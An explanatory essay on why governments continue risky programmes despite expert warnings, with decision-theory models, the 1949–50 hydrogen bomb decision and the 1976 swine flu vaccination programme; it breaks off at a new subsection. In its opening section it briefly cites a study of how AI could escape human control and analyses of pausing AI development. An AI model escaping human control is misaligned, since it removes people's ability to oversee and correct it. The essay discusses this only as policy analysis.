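# Why governments continue risky AI programmes despite warnings from technical experts

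## What a technical warning is and how a government can answer it

Governments run programmes that can do serious harm if they go wrong, such as nuclear weapons, crewed spacecraft and mass vaccination. Newer examples include software that decides whether a citizen owes the state money, and the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scientists and engineers who know such a programme well sometimes advise against continuing it, and governments sometimes continue anyway. Explanations range from recklessness to sound judgement, and which one fits depends on who gave the warning, exactly what they said, and what reasons the government had to continue.

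A technical warning is a statement by people with relevant expertise, to those who can change a programme, that the programme carries a specified risk. An override is a decision to continue the programme after such a warning. The term "override" implies no blame, since some overrides are justified.

Experts inside government, such as an agency's own engineers or testers, usually know the programme well but often depend on it for their jobs. Outside scientists are freer to speak but may not have the secret or commercial details. A supplier's engineers can know a component better than anyone in government, but their employer could lose a contract. Officials shorten advice before passing it up to ministers, so a minister may read "some residual risk" where an engineer wrote a number. Politicians make the decision and answer to voters for the result.

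American law sets out part of this division of labour. The United States Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023) says that outside committees are to be "advisory only" and that the responsible official decides the matter. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the President or a delegate has a year to send Congress proposals for action or reasons for taking none. The chapter does not cover committees made up entirely of federal employees, and it exempts the Central Intelligence Agency. The chapter therefore gives an agency engineer who warns a manager no right to a reply.

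Politicians have to weigh the risk that experts estimate against the programme's benefits, the progress of rivals, the budget and the wishes of voters. Engineers have no special authority on most of these, so a government that overrides a technical warning is not necessarily making a mistake.

### The basic calculation

Let B be the benefit still to come from a programme, L the loss if it fails, and p the probability of that failure. The expected loss is p multiplied by L, and the programme is worth continuing if

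B > pL.

Suppose the loss would be a thousand times the benefit, so that L = 1,000B. If one adviser puts p at 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10B, ten times the benefit, and the government should stop. If another puts p at 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 0.1B, and the government should continue. The advisers may agree about the benefit, the size of the disaster and the rule, but they give opposite advice because the break-even probability, B divided by L, is 1 in 1,000, which lies between their estimates. Had they said 1 in 20 and 1 in 500, both would have advised stopping. Real estimates can differ by more than the hundredfold gap in the first example, as those of NASA's engineers and managers did in the 1980s on the chance of losing a space shuttle.

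A minister who cannot tell which adviser is right has to average the two estimates, and the pessimist's higher estimate affects the average more. If the minister gives the pessimist more than a 1-in-11 chance of being right, the averaged p rises above 1 in 1,000 and stopping is better than continuing.

The American judge Learned Hand (1947) set out a test of this kind for negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a barge called the Anna C broke away from a pier in New York and sank with its cargo of flour. The man in charge of it had been ashore for 21 hours. Hand reasoned that an owner is liable for not taking precautions if their burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the injury it would cause. In this case the burden was keeping someone aboard during working hours, and the crowded wartime harbour made the expected harm large. Hand did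 not put figures on any of the three quantities.

Figures are hardest to find for the greatest losses. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how AI could escape human control, puts the economic cost of human extinction at $543.5 trillion. This is the midpoint between an estimate of the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, and the jurist Richard Posner's figure of $600 trillion, which values each life at $50,000. If L is $543.5 trillion, a probability of 1 in 10,000 means an expected loss of about $54 billion, and 1 in 100 means about $5.4 trillion. Posner's figure would rise in proportion to the value placed on a life, and the calculation doesn't determine what that value should be.

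The assumed benefit can dominate the result just as easily. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk people now alive should accept for AI far more capable than humans. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that if such AI went well, it would bring medicine that extends this to about 1,400 years. A probability x of universal death is then worth accepting as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If the medicine extended the 40 years to only 60, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. The argument counts only existing people, so anyone who also gives weight to the generations that extinction would prevent will set a lower limit.

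### When a pause is better

A government can usually pause a programme instead of stopping or continuing it. A pause may give engineers time to lower the probability of failure from p to a smaller number, q. The loss from delay, D, is what the government believes it would lose by waiting, such as money, votes or ground to a rival.

Measured against having no programme, continuing at once is worth B − pL, pausing and then continuing is worth B − D − qL, and stopping is worth zero. A pause is therefore better than continuing at once when (p − q)L > D, and better than stopping when B > D + qL. The table keeps L at 1,000B and assumes that D is 0.2B and that a pause makes failure twenty times less likely (q = p/20).

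| Estimate of p | Continue now | Pause, then continue | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −9B | +0.3B | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | +0.75B | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | +0.9B | +0.795B | 0 |

The pessimist, who would have cancelled the programme, can now support it after a pause. The optimist would still rather continue without one, but pausing is only about 0.1B worse than continuing if the optimist is right. If the pessimist is right, continuing is 9.3B worse than pausing.

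All this depends on how well the pause works. If it made failure only ten times less likely, the pessimist would value it at −0.2B and go back to advising cancellation. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats this as the central unknown in proposals to slow AI, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. In Gan's scenario, a developer has to make its final model about 57 times less dangerous to stay under a monthly limit on risk. That takes at least 17.2 months, even if all its computing power goes into safety research. The schedule allows 30 months: 18 at full speed and 12 of delay before a rival could catch up. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The inputs are judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project,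 so the numbers are only illustrative. Gan also points out that systems already in use remain dangerous during a pause, which removes only the danger of building something stronger.

Bostrom finds that rapid safety progress favours going ahead early, because a short wait is enough. Very slow progress usually does too, because waiting adds almost no safety. The longest worthwhile delays come when progress is between these extremes. Stopping also carries a risk in Bostrom's account, because 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and better medicine might save some of them.

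### Past spending and the burden of proof

B covers only benefits still to come. Money, time or reputation already spent is a sunk cost, which should be left out of the comparison because no decision made now can recover it. For example, a household may have spent £10,000 on an extension and need another £5,000 to finish it. If the finished room will add £12,000 to the value of the house, the household should finish it, even though the project as a whole loses £3,000. If the room will add only £4,000, the household should stop and accept the loss of the £10,000. Heavy past spending therefore does not show that a decision to continue is wrong.

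Escalation of commitment is putting more into a failing course of action because of what has already gone into it. For example, a driver pays for a third repair to a worn-out car because otherwise the first two would have been a waste. Psychologists have tested how far politicians share this habit, but a politician can also act out of self-interest. A minister who cancels a programme may lose office over it. Unlike money already spent, that loss lies in the future, so the minister has a personal reason to count it, while the public that bears L has none. A decision that looks like escalation may therefore be a correct calculation of the minister's interest rather than the public's.

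The burden of proof is the duty to make the case, and it matters most when nobody can establish p. In the earlier example, if critics must show that p is above 1 in 1,000 and cannot, the programme continues. If its sponsors must instead show that p is below 1 in 1,000 and cannot, the programme stops, even though the evidence is the same. Either rule can lead to the wrong decision. Demanding proof of safety, for example, will block some harmless programmes, because some warnings are false alarms, as American health officials found with swine flu in 1976.

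### Who judges the risk

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of how science and politics interact, has long argued that technical advice cannot be neatly separated from policy. On the simplest view, it can be: experts estimate the probability of harm and politicians do the rest. A 1983 report by the US National Research Council, known as the Red Book, defined risk assessment as a purely technical activity and left economic and social factors to "risk management". Jasanoff's book *The Fifth Branch* (1990) studied American scientific advisory committees, which she regards as in effect a further branch of government. In *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, she says the book's key insight is that no boundary between science and policy exists beforehand, and that people draw it in the course of giving advice.

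*Judgment Under Siege* (Jasanoff, 2005) recounts how American agencies in the 1970s had to estimate the cancer risk of chemicals before any harm appeared. They assumed that no dose was safe, extrapolated in a straight line from high doses to low ones, and treated humans as being as sensitive as the most sensitive test animals. Industry called these assumptions scientifically untenable. Each assumption raised the estimated risk, and the agencies adopted them under laws that required them to prevent harm. A probability produced this way already contains a decision about the burden of proof, so two advisers can reach very different estimates without either making an arithmetic error.

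Roger Pielke's *The Honest Broker* (2007) distinguishes the roles an adviser can choose. Jasanoff's review in American Scientist (2008) describes the book's main illustration, a visitor who asks where to eat. A pure scientist explains what a healthy diet contains, a science arbiter answers whatever questions the visitor has, an issue advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant, and an honest broker provides information on all the restaurants. Pielke's online introduction, *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, adds the stealth issue advocate, who disguises advocacy as science. A science arbiter might say, "The chance of failure is 1 in 100." An issue advocate might say, "Cancel the programme," a recommendation that also depends on the programme's benefit and on what a rival may do. Many warnings contain both an estimate and a recommendation, so a government that dislikes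 the estimate can reply to the recommendation instead.

Pielke also separates two kinds of dispute. People in a hall who hear that a tornado is coming need facts, and once they have them will mostly agree on what to do. More research will not bring people who disagree about abortion to agreement. Jasanoff objects that questions move from one kind to the other as knowledge grows. Burning carbon, for instance, looked like a matter of lifestyle until climate science changed that. Her objection has most force for new technologies, where p is itself in dispute. Jasanoff (2013) writes in *Watching the Watchers* that advisers in this position can offer "at best educated guesses and reasoned judgments". Pielke's roles still help sort the sentences of a warning, but they cannot show how far to trust the number in it.

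### Five answers

A government that means to continue can reject the finding. It can accept the finding but judge delay to be worse, or promise a fix while the programme continues. It can call the objection moral or political instead of technical. Or it can remove, silence or reorganise the adviser. Steve Rayner's *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012) lists similar strategies for institutions in general: denial, dismissal, diversion and displacement. Rayner calls these strategies implicit. An institution needs a simplified picture of the world to act, and it shuts out knowledge that contradicts the picture, perhaps without anyone deciding to suppress it.

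A government that rejects the finding disputes p or L. It may be right to do so, since experts are sometimes wrong and other experts may say so. But rejecting a correct finding can kill people. *The Subterranean War on Science* (Lewandowsky, Mann and colleagues, 2013) cites an estimate that more than 300,000 South Africans died needlessly in the early 2000s because President Mbeki's government preferred garlic and beetroot to antiretroviral drugs as a treatment for AIDS.

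A government that accepts the finding but fears delay more is claiming that D exceeds (p − q)L. This is the most respectable reply in form, because it accepts the expert's number. It is also hard to check, because the government usually supplies the value of D itself, often from secret intelligence about a rival, and the engineers who gave the warning cannot contest it.

A government that answers a warning by promising a fix is claiming that the risk will fall without delaying the programme. But the programme still runs at the higher risk until the fix arrives, and the repair takes people and money that are also needed to keep the programme on schedule. Bostrom defends a version of this approach for AI, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He proposes developing AI quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Such a plan is only as good as the assurance that someone will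 be able to call the pause when the time comes.

A government can answer a technical warning by treating it as an ethical or political objection, on which politicians have the last word. In the 2004 US election campaign, prominent scientists attacked President George W. Bush's limits on support for embryonic stem cell research. Bush replied in a debate that "science is important, but so is ethics", which Jasanoff reads as an attempt to move the dispute into an area where politicians are acknowledged to have final authority. Those scientists wanted research to go ahead and were not warning against it, but a government can give the same reply to an engineer who reports that a weapon will not work. The reply is sometimes fair, as when the engineer would oppose the weapon even if it did work.

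The adviser in the best-known British dismissal, unlike most experts who give warnings, thought the government was overstating a danger. Corbyn (2009) reported in *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* that Alan Johnson, the minister responsible for drugs policy, had removed David Nutt as head of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Nutt had said in a lecture that smoking cannabis carried only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness. Johnson argued, in Times Higher Education's *Outrage over drug adviser's dismissal*, that Nutt could not be "both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy". This is close to Pielke's distinction between arbiter and advocate, with the minister deciding where the line falls.

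Reorganisation draws less attention because nobody has to lose their job. In 2003 the White House budget office proposed to supervise outside review of the science behind major regulations. The plan would have covered 200 or more draft documents a year. About two thirds of the 187 written responses were critical. The office narrowed the plan in 2004 but kept its core. In Jasanoff's view, the language of scientific integrity masked a shift of power from the regulators to the White House.

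Nutt's dismissal led to a set of rules, which officials drafted after pressure from leading scientists, according to the British Ecological Society's *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*. Under the UK government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, ministers should not reject independent advice before it is published, and they should publicly explain any decision that departs from it. They should normally meet a scientific committee's chair before deciding to refuse its advice. The UK government's *Good practice guidelines for Science Advisory Committees*, updated in July 2026, still call for the reasons to be made public. These rules allow a minister to override the advice if the reasons are on the record.

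## The hydrogen bomb decision, 1949–1950

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms of uranium or plutonium, a process called fission. A hydrogen bomb adds fusion, which joins light atoms such as deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Its power has no upper limit, because designers can always add more deuterium. American physicists had discussed such a weapon, which they called the Super, since 1942, and by 1949 they expected it to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The scientists who advised the government against it that autumn thought it would probably work, and most of the harm they warned of would occur only if it did.

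In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, conducted in August. At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had predicted that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb, and the test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The weapons physicist Herbert York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in Washington was surprised anyway, many because they had forgotten the prediction or had never heard it.

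A campaign for the Super began within weeks. Lewis Strauss was one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran nuclear weapons development. On 5 October he asked for an effort comparable to the wartime atomic bomb project. Two Berkeley physicists, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's atomic energy committee, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. *In Any Light*, by the historians Galison and Bernstein (1989), gives their reasons: a leading Soviet physicist was an authority on light elements, and a country behind in atomic bombs had every incentive to try something else. John Manley, associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told its staff that their ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable for it.

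The commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers whose technical advice it had almost always followed. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, chaired the committee. It had endorsed slow work on the Super since 1947, and by Teller's count three senior physicists had spent a combined total of about 11 months on it in two years. On 21 October Oppenheimer wrote that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", but nine days later he signed a report opposing it. He later credited the change to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, who had said the bomb would be built "over my dead body".

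### The committee's report

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on 28–30 October 1949. Their report contained a technical assessment of the Super and a recommendation, and the assessment was more favourable than the recommendation (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

In the design of the time, a fission bomb would heat a mixture of deuterium and tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that burns more easily, and the mixture would ignite a larger mass of pure deuterium. The committee's members wrote that the only experiment that would add much to their confidence in any model was exploding a real device. More theory would help but could not be decisive, and it might take many tests to find a model that worked or to establish that none could. They were also unsure whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs. Still, they thought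 an "imaginative and concerted attack" on the problem had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. York cites that estimate against the later accusation that the committee exaggerated the difficulties to support its moral views.

The programme would also reduce the material available for other weapons. Reactors make both tritium and plutonium by adding neutrons to other elements, and a neutron used for one cannot be used for the other. A plutonium atom weighs about 80 times as much as a tritium atom, so making a kilogram of tritium uses as many neutrons as making 80 kilograms of plutonium. That figure comes from Los Alamos' *Status of Thermonuclear Development* (1950), which Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, wrote with the physicist John Wheeler. *Making Light of the Light Elements*, a history of the programme, describes tritium as a latent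 obstacle that Los Alamos scientists recognised later than their shortage of computing power.

The strategic and moral objections appeared mainly in two annexes. Conant, Oppenheimer and four others signed the majority annex, which called the Super a possible "weapon of genocide" and concluded that it "should never be produced". They argued that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from building one too, and that if the Soviets used one, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough for reprisal. They also argued that the United States could set an example of limits on total war by holding back.

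The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi signed the minority annex. It condemned the weapon more harshly than the majority annex did, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but its proposal was more practical. Fermi and Rabi wanted the President to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries would very probably detect a test.

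The members still supported other work on nuclear weapons. The same report recommended atomic weapons for battlefield use and faster work on producing fissionable material. It also supported testing a "booster", an atomic bomb in which a little fusion makes the fission more efficient.

Galison and Bernstein find serious gaps in the eight members' reasoning. The members never explained why a weapon they had been content to pursue slowly since 1947 had become one that nobody should build. The two groups also did not argue out their main difference, which was whether the United States would need a Super if the Soviet Union had one.

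### How officials answered

The commissioners split three to two. The chairman, David Lilienthal, advised against development, as did Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controlling such weapons and, if that failed, to go ahead. All five agreed on a list of technical premises, which Lilienthal sent to President Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949). The advisers had estimated a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, given a concerted effort. The memorandum changed this to a better than even chance that the bomb "can be made to work", with a probable minimum of three years. It also stated that the hydrogen bomb might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy in retaliation by 1956, compared with making more atomic bombs.

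The commissioners told Truman that their role here "should be more than that of experts", and went on to discuss diplomacy and world opinion. This was candid, but it let their opponents choose which arguments to answer. McMahon challenged the moral argument in a letter of some 5,000 words. He asked what the ethical difference was between one Super that would scorch 1,000 square miles and 143 atomic bombs that would destroy the same area. Strauss, in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, acknowledged that the Super was a weapon of mass destruction on a new scale but replied that the atomic bomb had been one too. He added that some of the same advisers had recommended fusion research in June 1945. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote that it was "folly to argue whether one weapon is more immoral than another".

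McMahon's question was fair, and Conant's group had no precise reply. But none of these answers addressed whether a flame would spread through deuterium. The Chiefs came closest, estimating that it would cost $100 million to $200 million to develop a single weapon and find out. Because only a test could resolve the committee's doubt, that doubt became a reason to proceed.

A separate technical report might have forced officials to consider a narrower question, such as whether to do the calculations before committing reactors to tritium production. It might equally have hurt the opponents' case, because an official who read only the technical pages would have learned that the weapon had a better than even chance of working, which would encourage a government that wanted one.

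The committee member Lee DuBridge made the most useful technical argument in a letter that December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times the area. Against any realistic target, DuBridge estimated, about 30 atomic bombs would do the same job. A Super would need the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and making its tritium would take up reactor time that could produce four more, so each Super would displace eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other resources, DuBridge estimated that a Super would destroy only two to three times as much area as atomic bombs made with the same resources. The military could have checked this estimate. In the same letter, DuBridge went on to discuss psychology, diplomacy and morals.

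The military had little analysis to counter this. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had told the October meeting that the Super's chief value was "psychological". The head of the Pentagon's liaison committee on atomic weapons admitted in November that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it, but said that having a weapon always produced ideas.

### "Can the Russians do it?"

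Truman asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson favoured the bomb, and Acheson's vote would decide the matter. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer but was not persuaded. An associate remembered him asking, "How can you persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'?" The three advisers met only twice, and by 19 January 1950 Truman had already told Acheson that a paper from the Joint Chiefs made good sense.

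Secrecy and politics hurried the decision. Truman had barred government employees and advisers from discussing the Super in public, but newspapers were beginning to report the dispute, and McMahon warned the President that a senator might denounce him on the floor of Congress. Secrecy also left some advisers poorly informed. George Kennan, the State Department's chief policy planner, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. The former presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy (1982), in The New York Review of Books, argues that the ban on public discussion particularly hurt the bomb's opponents, because the scientists on the committee obeyed it and went home while the bomb's supporters lobbied.

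On 31 January the three men took Truman a recommendation to proceed. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, the President asked, "Can the Russians do it?" All three nodded. "In that case," Truman said, "we have no choice."

Nobody had disputed that the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The commissioners had told Truman in November that the Russians could probably develop one in about the same time as the Americans. The disagreement was over what would follow if they did. Strauss and Smyth had argued the point on a single sheet of paper. Strauss asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and whether it was reasonable to assume that they might try, and Smyth wrote yes to both. Strauss then asked whether America could afford not to have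 one. Smyth wrote "I don't know" and asked in return whether America could afford the international situation that it was partly responsible for.

The Joint Chiefs wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the Super and the United States to lack it. Officials have since said much the same about China and AI. This argument treats the loss from delay, D, as so large that no estimate of the danger can outweigh it. The committee had given a reason to think D was small, which was that the atomic stockpile would deter a Soviet Super as well as it deterred anything else. Truman did not address that reason when he asked only whether the Soviets could build the Super.

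The political risk to Truman of holding back was clearer. In a poll taken around the time of the announcement, 73 per cent favoured the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, although about half of those asked would have preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow first. The communists had just won in China, and Truman's opponents were accusing his administration of losing the country.

*Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman, 1950) said only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons". William Foster, a Pentagon official, later recalled in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* that Truman had privately ordered work on the means of delivering the bomb to go on alongside the experimental work. Acheson had wanted to include a passage explicitly telling Truman to leave the decision on production for later, but dropped it when Johnson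 objected. A secret order for an all-out effort followed in March.

### The tests

The technical doubts proved well founded. In August 1950, six months into the programme, Teller and Wheeler reported that it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or made economic sense. The crucial question was whether a cylinder of deuterium lit at one end would burn along its length. A 1947 calculation had yielded a "probable yes", but corrected data had weakened that conclusion. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was working on the problem with Fermi, who had called the weapon evil but helped with the calculations after Truman's decision. Historians generally treat the work of Ulam and his colleagues that year as the end of the original design, though Teller and Wheeler did not rule it out and hoped new computers would settle the question.

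Early in 1951 Teller and Ulam found a new design, in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. Oppenheimer later called the new programme "technically so sweet" that nobody could argue with it on technical grounds. The new design removed his technical objection, which had applied to the earlier one. He did not press the majority's moral objection again, although it applied to any Super.

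The first full test, code-named Mike, took place in the Pacific on 1 November 1952 and released the energy of 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. Three years earlier, the committee had estimated a better than even chance of success within five years. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device involving fusion that was a few dozen times as powerful as a standard atomic bomb. York does not count it as a superbomb because it used a large amount of fissionable material to burn a small amount of fusion fuel. By his definition, the first Soviet superbomb came in November 1955.

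### The missed-chance debate

Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly from the options he was given, but was given too few. The United States could have proposed a ban on thermonuclear tests and monitored it from outside Soviet territory, the same way it had just detected the Soviet atomic test. Laboratories could have continued their calculations under the ban. The ban had to come before the first test, because afterwards each side would know that the weapon worked. Bundy thinks the Fermi–Rabi annex contained the essence of this plan, but he finds no sign that anyone in government ever asked the two physicists to elaborate.

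Bundy overstates the case in saying that nobody presented such alternatives to the President. Lilienthal's November memorandum cited the committee's views as an appendix and summarised the Fermi–Rabi condition in a sentence. It also put forward Dean and Strauss's plan for secret talks and included the premise that the United States could probably detect a first Soviet test. The memorandum therefore contained all the elements of a test ban, but Truman had nobody to combine them into a proposal and argue for it. By then the committee's majority had committed itself to renouncing the bomb whatever the Soviet Union did.

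York asks how dangerous it would have been to follow the committee's advice if the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. He assumes the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and started a crash programme on the Super after the Soviet test of August 1953.

| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
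| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by about five months. York thinks this lead would hardly have mattered, because building an arsenal takes years after a first test and America had the greater production capacity. America also had many more atomic bombs, including a design it tested in 1952 that was about as powerful as the Soviet device of 1953. In the most probable case, the Soviet Union would have been slower, because it would not have had the stimulus of the Mike test or whatever its scientists could learn from the fallout. York also thinks there was a chance, well below 50%, that delay would have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and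 Stalin.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that American physicists would have found the Teller–Ulam arrangement roughly on schedule. The idea came to them during calculations for a test that the crash programme was preparing, and a programme begun three years later might have found it sooner or not for some time. Bundy accepts York's technical case but argues that no president could have avoided severe political damage if the United States had held back and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

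Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, gave the most direct testimony against the idea that a chance had been missed. In his memoirs, published in 1990, he wrote that Stalin and his police chief Lavrenty Beria already understood what the weapon could do and that nothing would have stopped them from pursuing it. They would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a weakness, and pressed on either way. Sakharov was a young physicist who took no part in Stalin's decisions, so this is an informed judgement about his superiors. But the chronology supports it. He joined a Soviet group studying the hydrogen bomb in 1948 and proposed the basic design of the 1953 device that year, before the first Soviet atomic test and more than a year before Truman's announcement. Sakharov also recalled that colleagues collected snow after the Mike test to look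 for debris, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the sample down the drain. If so, fallout helped the Soviet designers less than York supposed.

This evidence undermines the hope that Stalin would have followed an American example. Bundy concedes that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid grounds for that hope. A test ban is harder to dismiss, because it did not depend on trusting Stalin. He might well have refused or cheated, but a refusal would have done the United States little harm. The first American fusion experiment did not take place until the spring of 1951, so the United States could have waited a year for an answer without postponing any tests. Bundy claims only that nobody found out whether Stalin would have agreed.

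### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer remained an adviser after losing the argument, but his opponents did not forget his position. In November 1953 William Borden, who had helped McMahon write his letter to Truman, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The government suspended his access to secrets, and a three-man board held hearings in the spring of 1954. The charges mainly concerned his past links with communists, but they also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

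A lawyer for the commission questioned Oppenheimer on the majority annex. He said the committee had made clear at the time that its opposition was not "unqualified and permanent". The lawyer read him the sentence that a super bomb "should never be produced" and asked whether it opposed only a crash programme. "No," he replied, in the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. "It opposed the program." Teller testified that he would feel "more secure" if public matters rested in other hands.

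The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's security clearance. Its chairman, Gordon Gray, put aside the charge about the hydrogen bomb but held that anyone advising on such matters should have a "genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy thought this made agreement with the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, a condition of employment. Such a rule would let advisers question how to build a weapon but not whether the country needed it.

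The commission, now chaired by Strauss, confirmed the result in June by four votes to one, citing Oppenheimer's character and associations rather than his advice on the bomb. Smyth, who had written "I don't know" on Strauss's list of questions, dissented. Oppenheimer never regained his clearance and died in 1967. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the commission's responsibilities, vacated the decision on the ground that the commission had broken its own rules in reaching it.

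## The swine flu vaccination programme, 1976

In 1976 the American government set out to vaccinate the whole population within months because experts had warned of a deadly influenza. It then continued over the objections of other experts, who wanted to store the vaccine until the disease reappeared. The disease never spread, and the vaccine paralysed a small number of people.

The outbreak began in January at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey. One sick recruit refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Martin Goldfield, the state's chief epidemiologist, had samples his laboratory could not identify, so he sent them to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks infectious diseases. On 12 February the CDC found that four men, including the one who died, had caught swine flu, which normally infects only pigs.

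*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), the fullest account of the episode, puts the final count at 13 sick men and one death. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Richard Krause, who had just become head of the federal infectious disease institute, puts the number at about 200 and recalls that most cases were mild. By March, searches had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

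Flu specialists were worried because they believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918–19, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Hardly anyone under 50 was likely to be immune. Many specialists also thought that the flu virus changed radically about once a decade and that a pandemic followed each time, but they had good observations of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968.

### "Probability unknown"

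The CDC's vaccine advisers met on 10 March. Most of them privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, but they disclosed these figures only later, to Neustadt and Fineberg. Few expected anything as severe as the 1918 pandemic, partly because antibiotics could now treat the pneumonia that had killed many of its victims. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make a vaccine and that the CDC should plan how to give it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor at the University of Washington, asked what evidence would lead them to stockpile the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered.

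David Sencer, the CDC's director, finished a memo to his superiors three days later. He wrote that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu and called the decision "go or no go". Of the four options he listed, he recommended buying vaccine for everyone and giving it through public clinics and private doctors, at a cost of $134 million. He argued that the administration could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

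The memo gave the government two weeks to decide. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and those that had just finished the next winter's supply were about to slaughter their roosters. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine. Injections could not start for months, but Sencer combined making the vaccine and giving it into one decision.

Officials strengthened the swine flu warning as they passed it to their superiors, though officials often soften warnings. David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, asked for the probability of a pandemic, and a health official, James Dickson, replied, "Unknown." Mathews reasoned that the probability must therefore be more than zero, and he thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a chance of 2 or 5 per cent had been too low to act on. That same morning he wrote to the White House budget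 director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976", though none of the CDC's advisers had predicted anything like that.

President Gerald Ford took up the question on 22 March. Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, would not give Ford a probability either, though he once offered "one to 99". Ford's aides warned him that he would gain nothing politically whether or not a pandemic came. Nobody raised the possibility of serious side effects or insurance trouble.

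Ford wanted to hear from scientists directly, and on 24 March a group came to the White House. It included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, rivals who had developed the two main polio vaccines, and both supported the programme. Alexander was not there because nobody had put him on the list. Ford asked for a show of hands, and every hand went up. He then asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see any doubters alone in the Oval Office. One scientist later regretted not telling him to hold off on injections until the threat was certain. Most of those Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed had assumed Ford had already decided.

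Ford announced the programme that afternoon. He said no one knew how serious the threat was, but that the country could not "take a chance with the health of our nation". He asked Congress for $135 million to make enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States", and signed the appropriation on 15 April.

The advisers' private estimates would have supported part of this decision. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that some advisers may have put the chance of a pandemic as low as 2 per cent, and the chance that it would be as severe as 1918 at another 2 per cent, for a combined chance of 1 in 2,500. If a repeat of 1918 would have killed one million people, the figure Mathews gave, the expected loss was 400 deaths, or 4,000 if the chance of a pandemic was 20 per cent. A vaccine that prevented all these deaths would have cost between about $34,000 and $335,000 per death prevented,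 and less if deaths in a milder pandemic were counted. This is a reasonable case for making the vaccine, but it doesn't show that anyone had to receive it before a second outbreak.

### Sabin's proposal to wait

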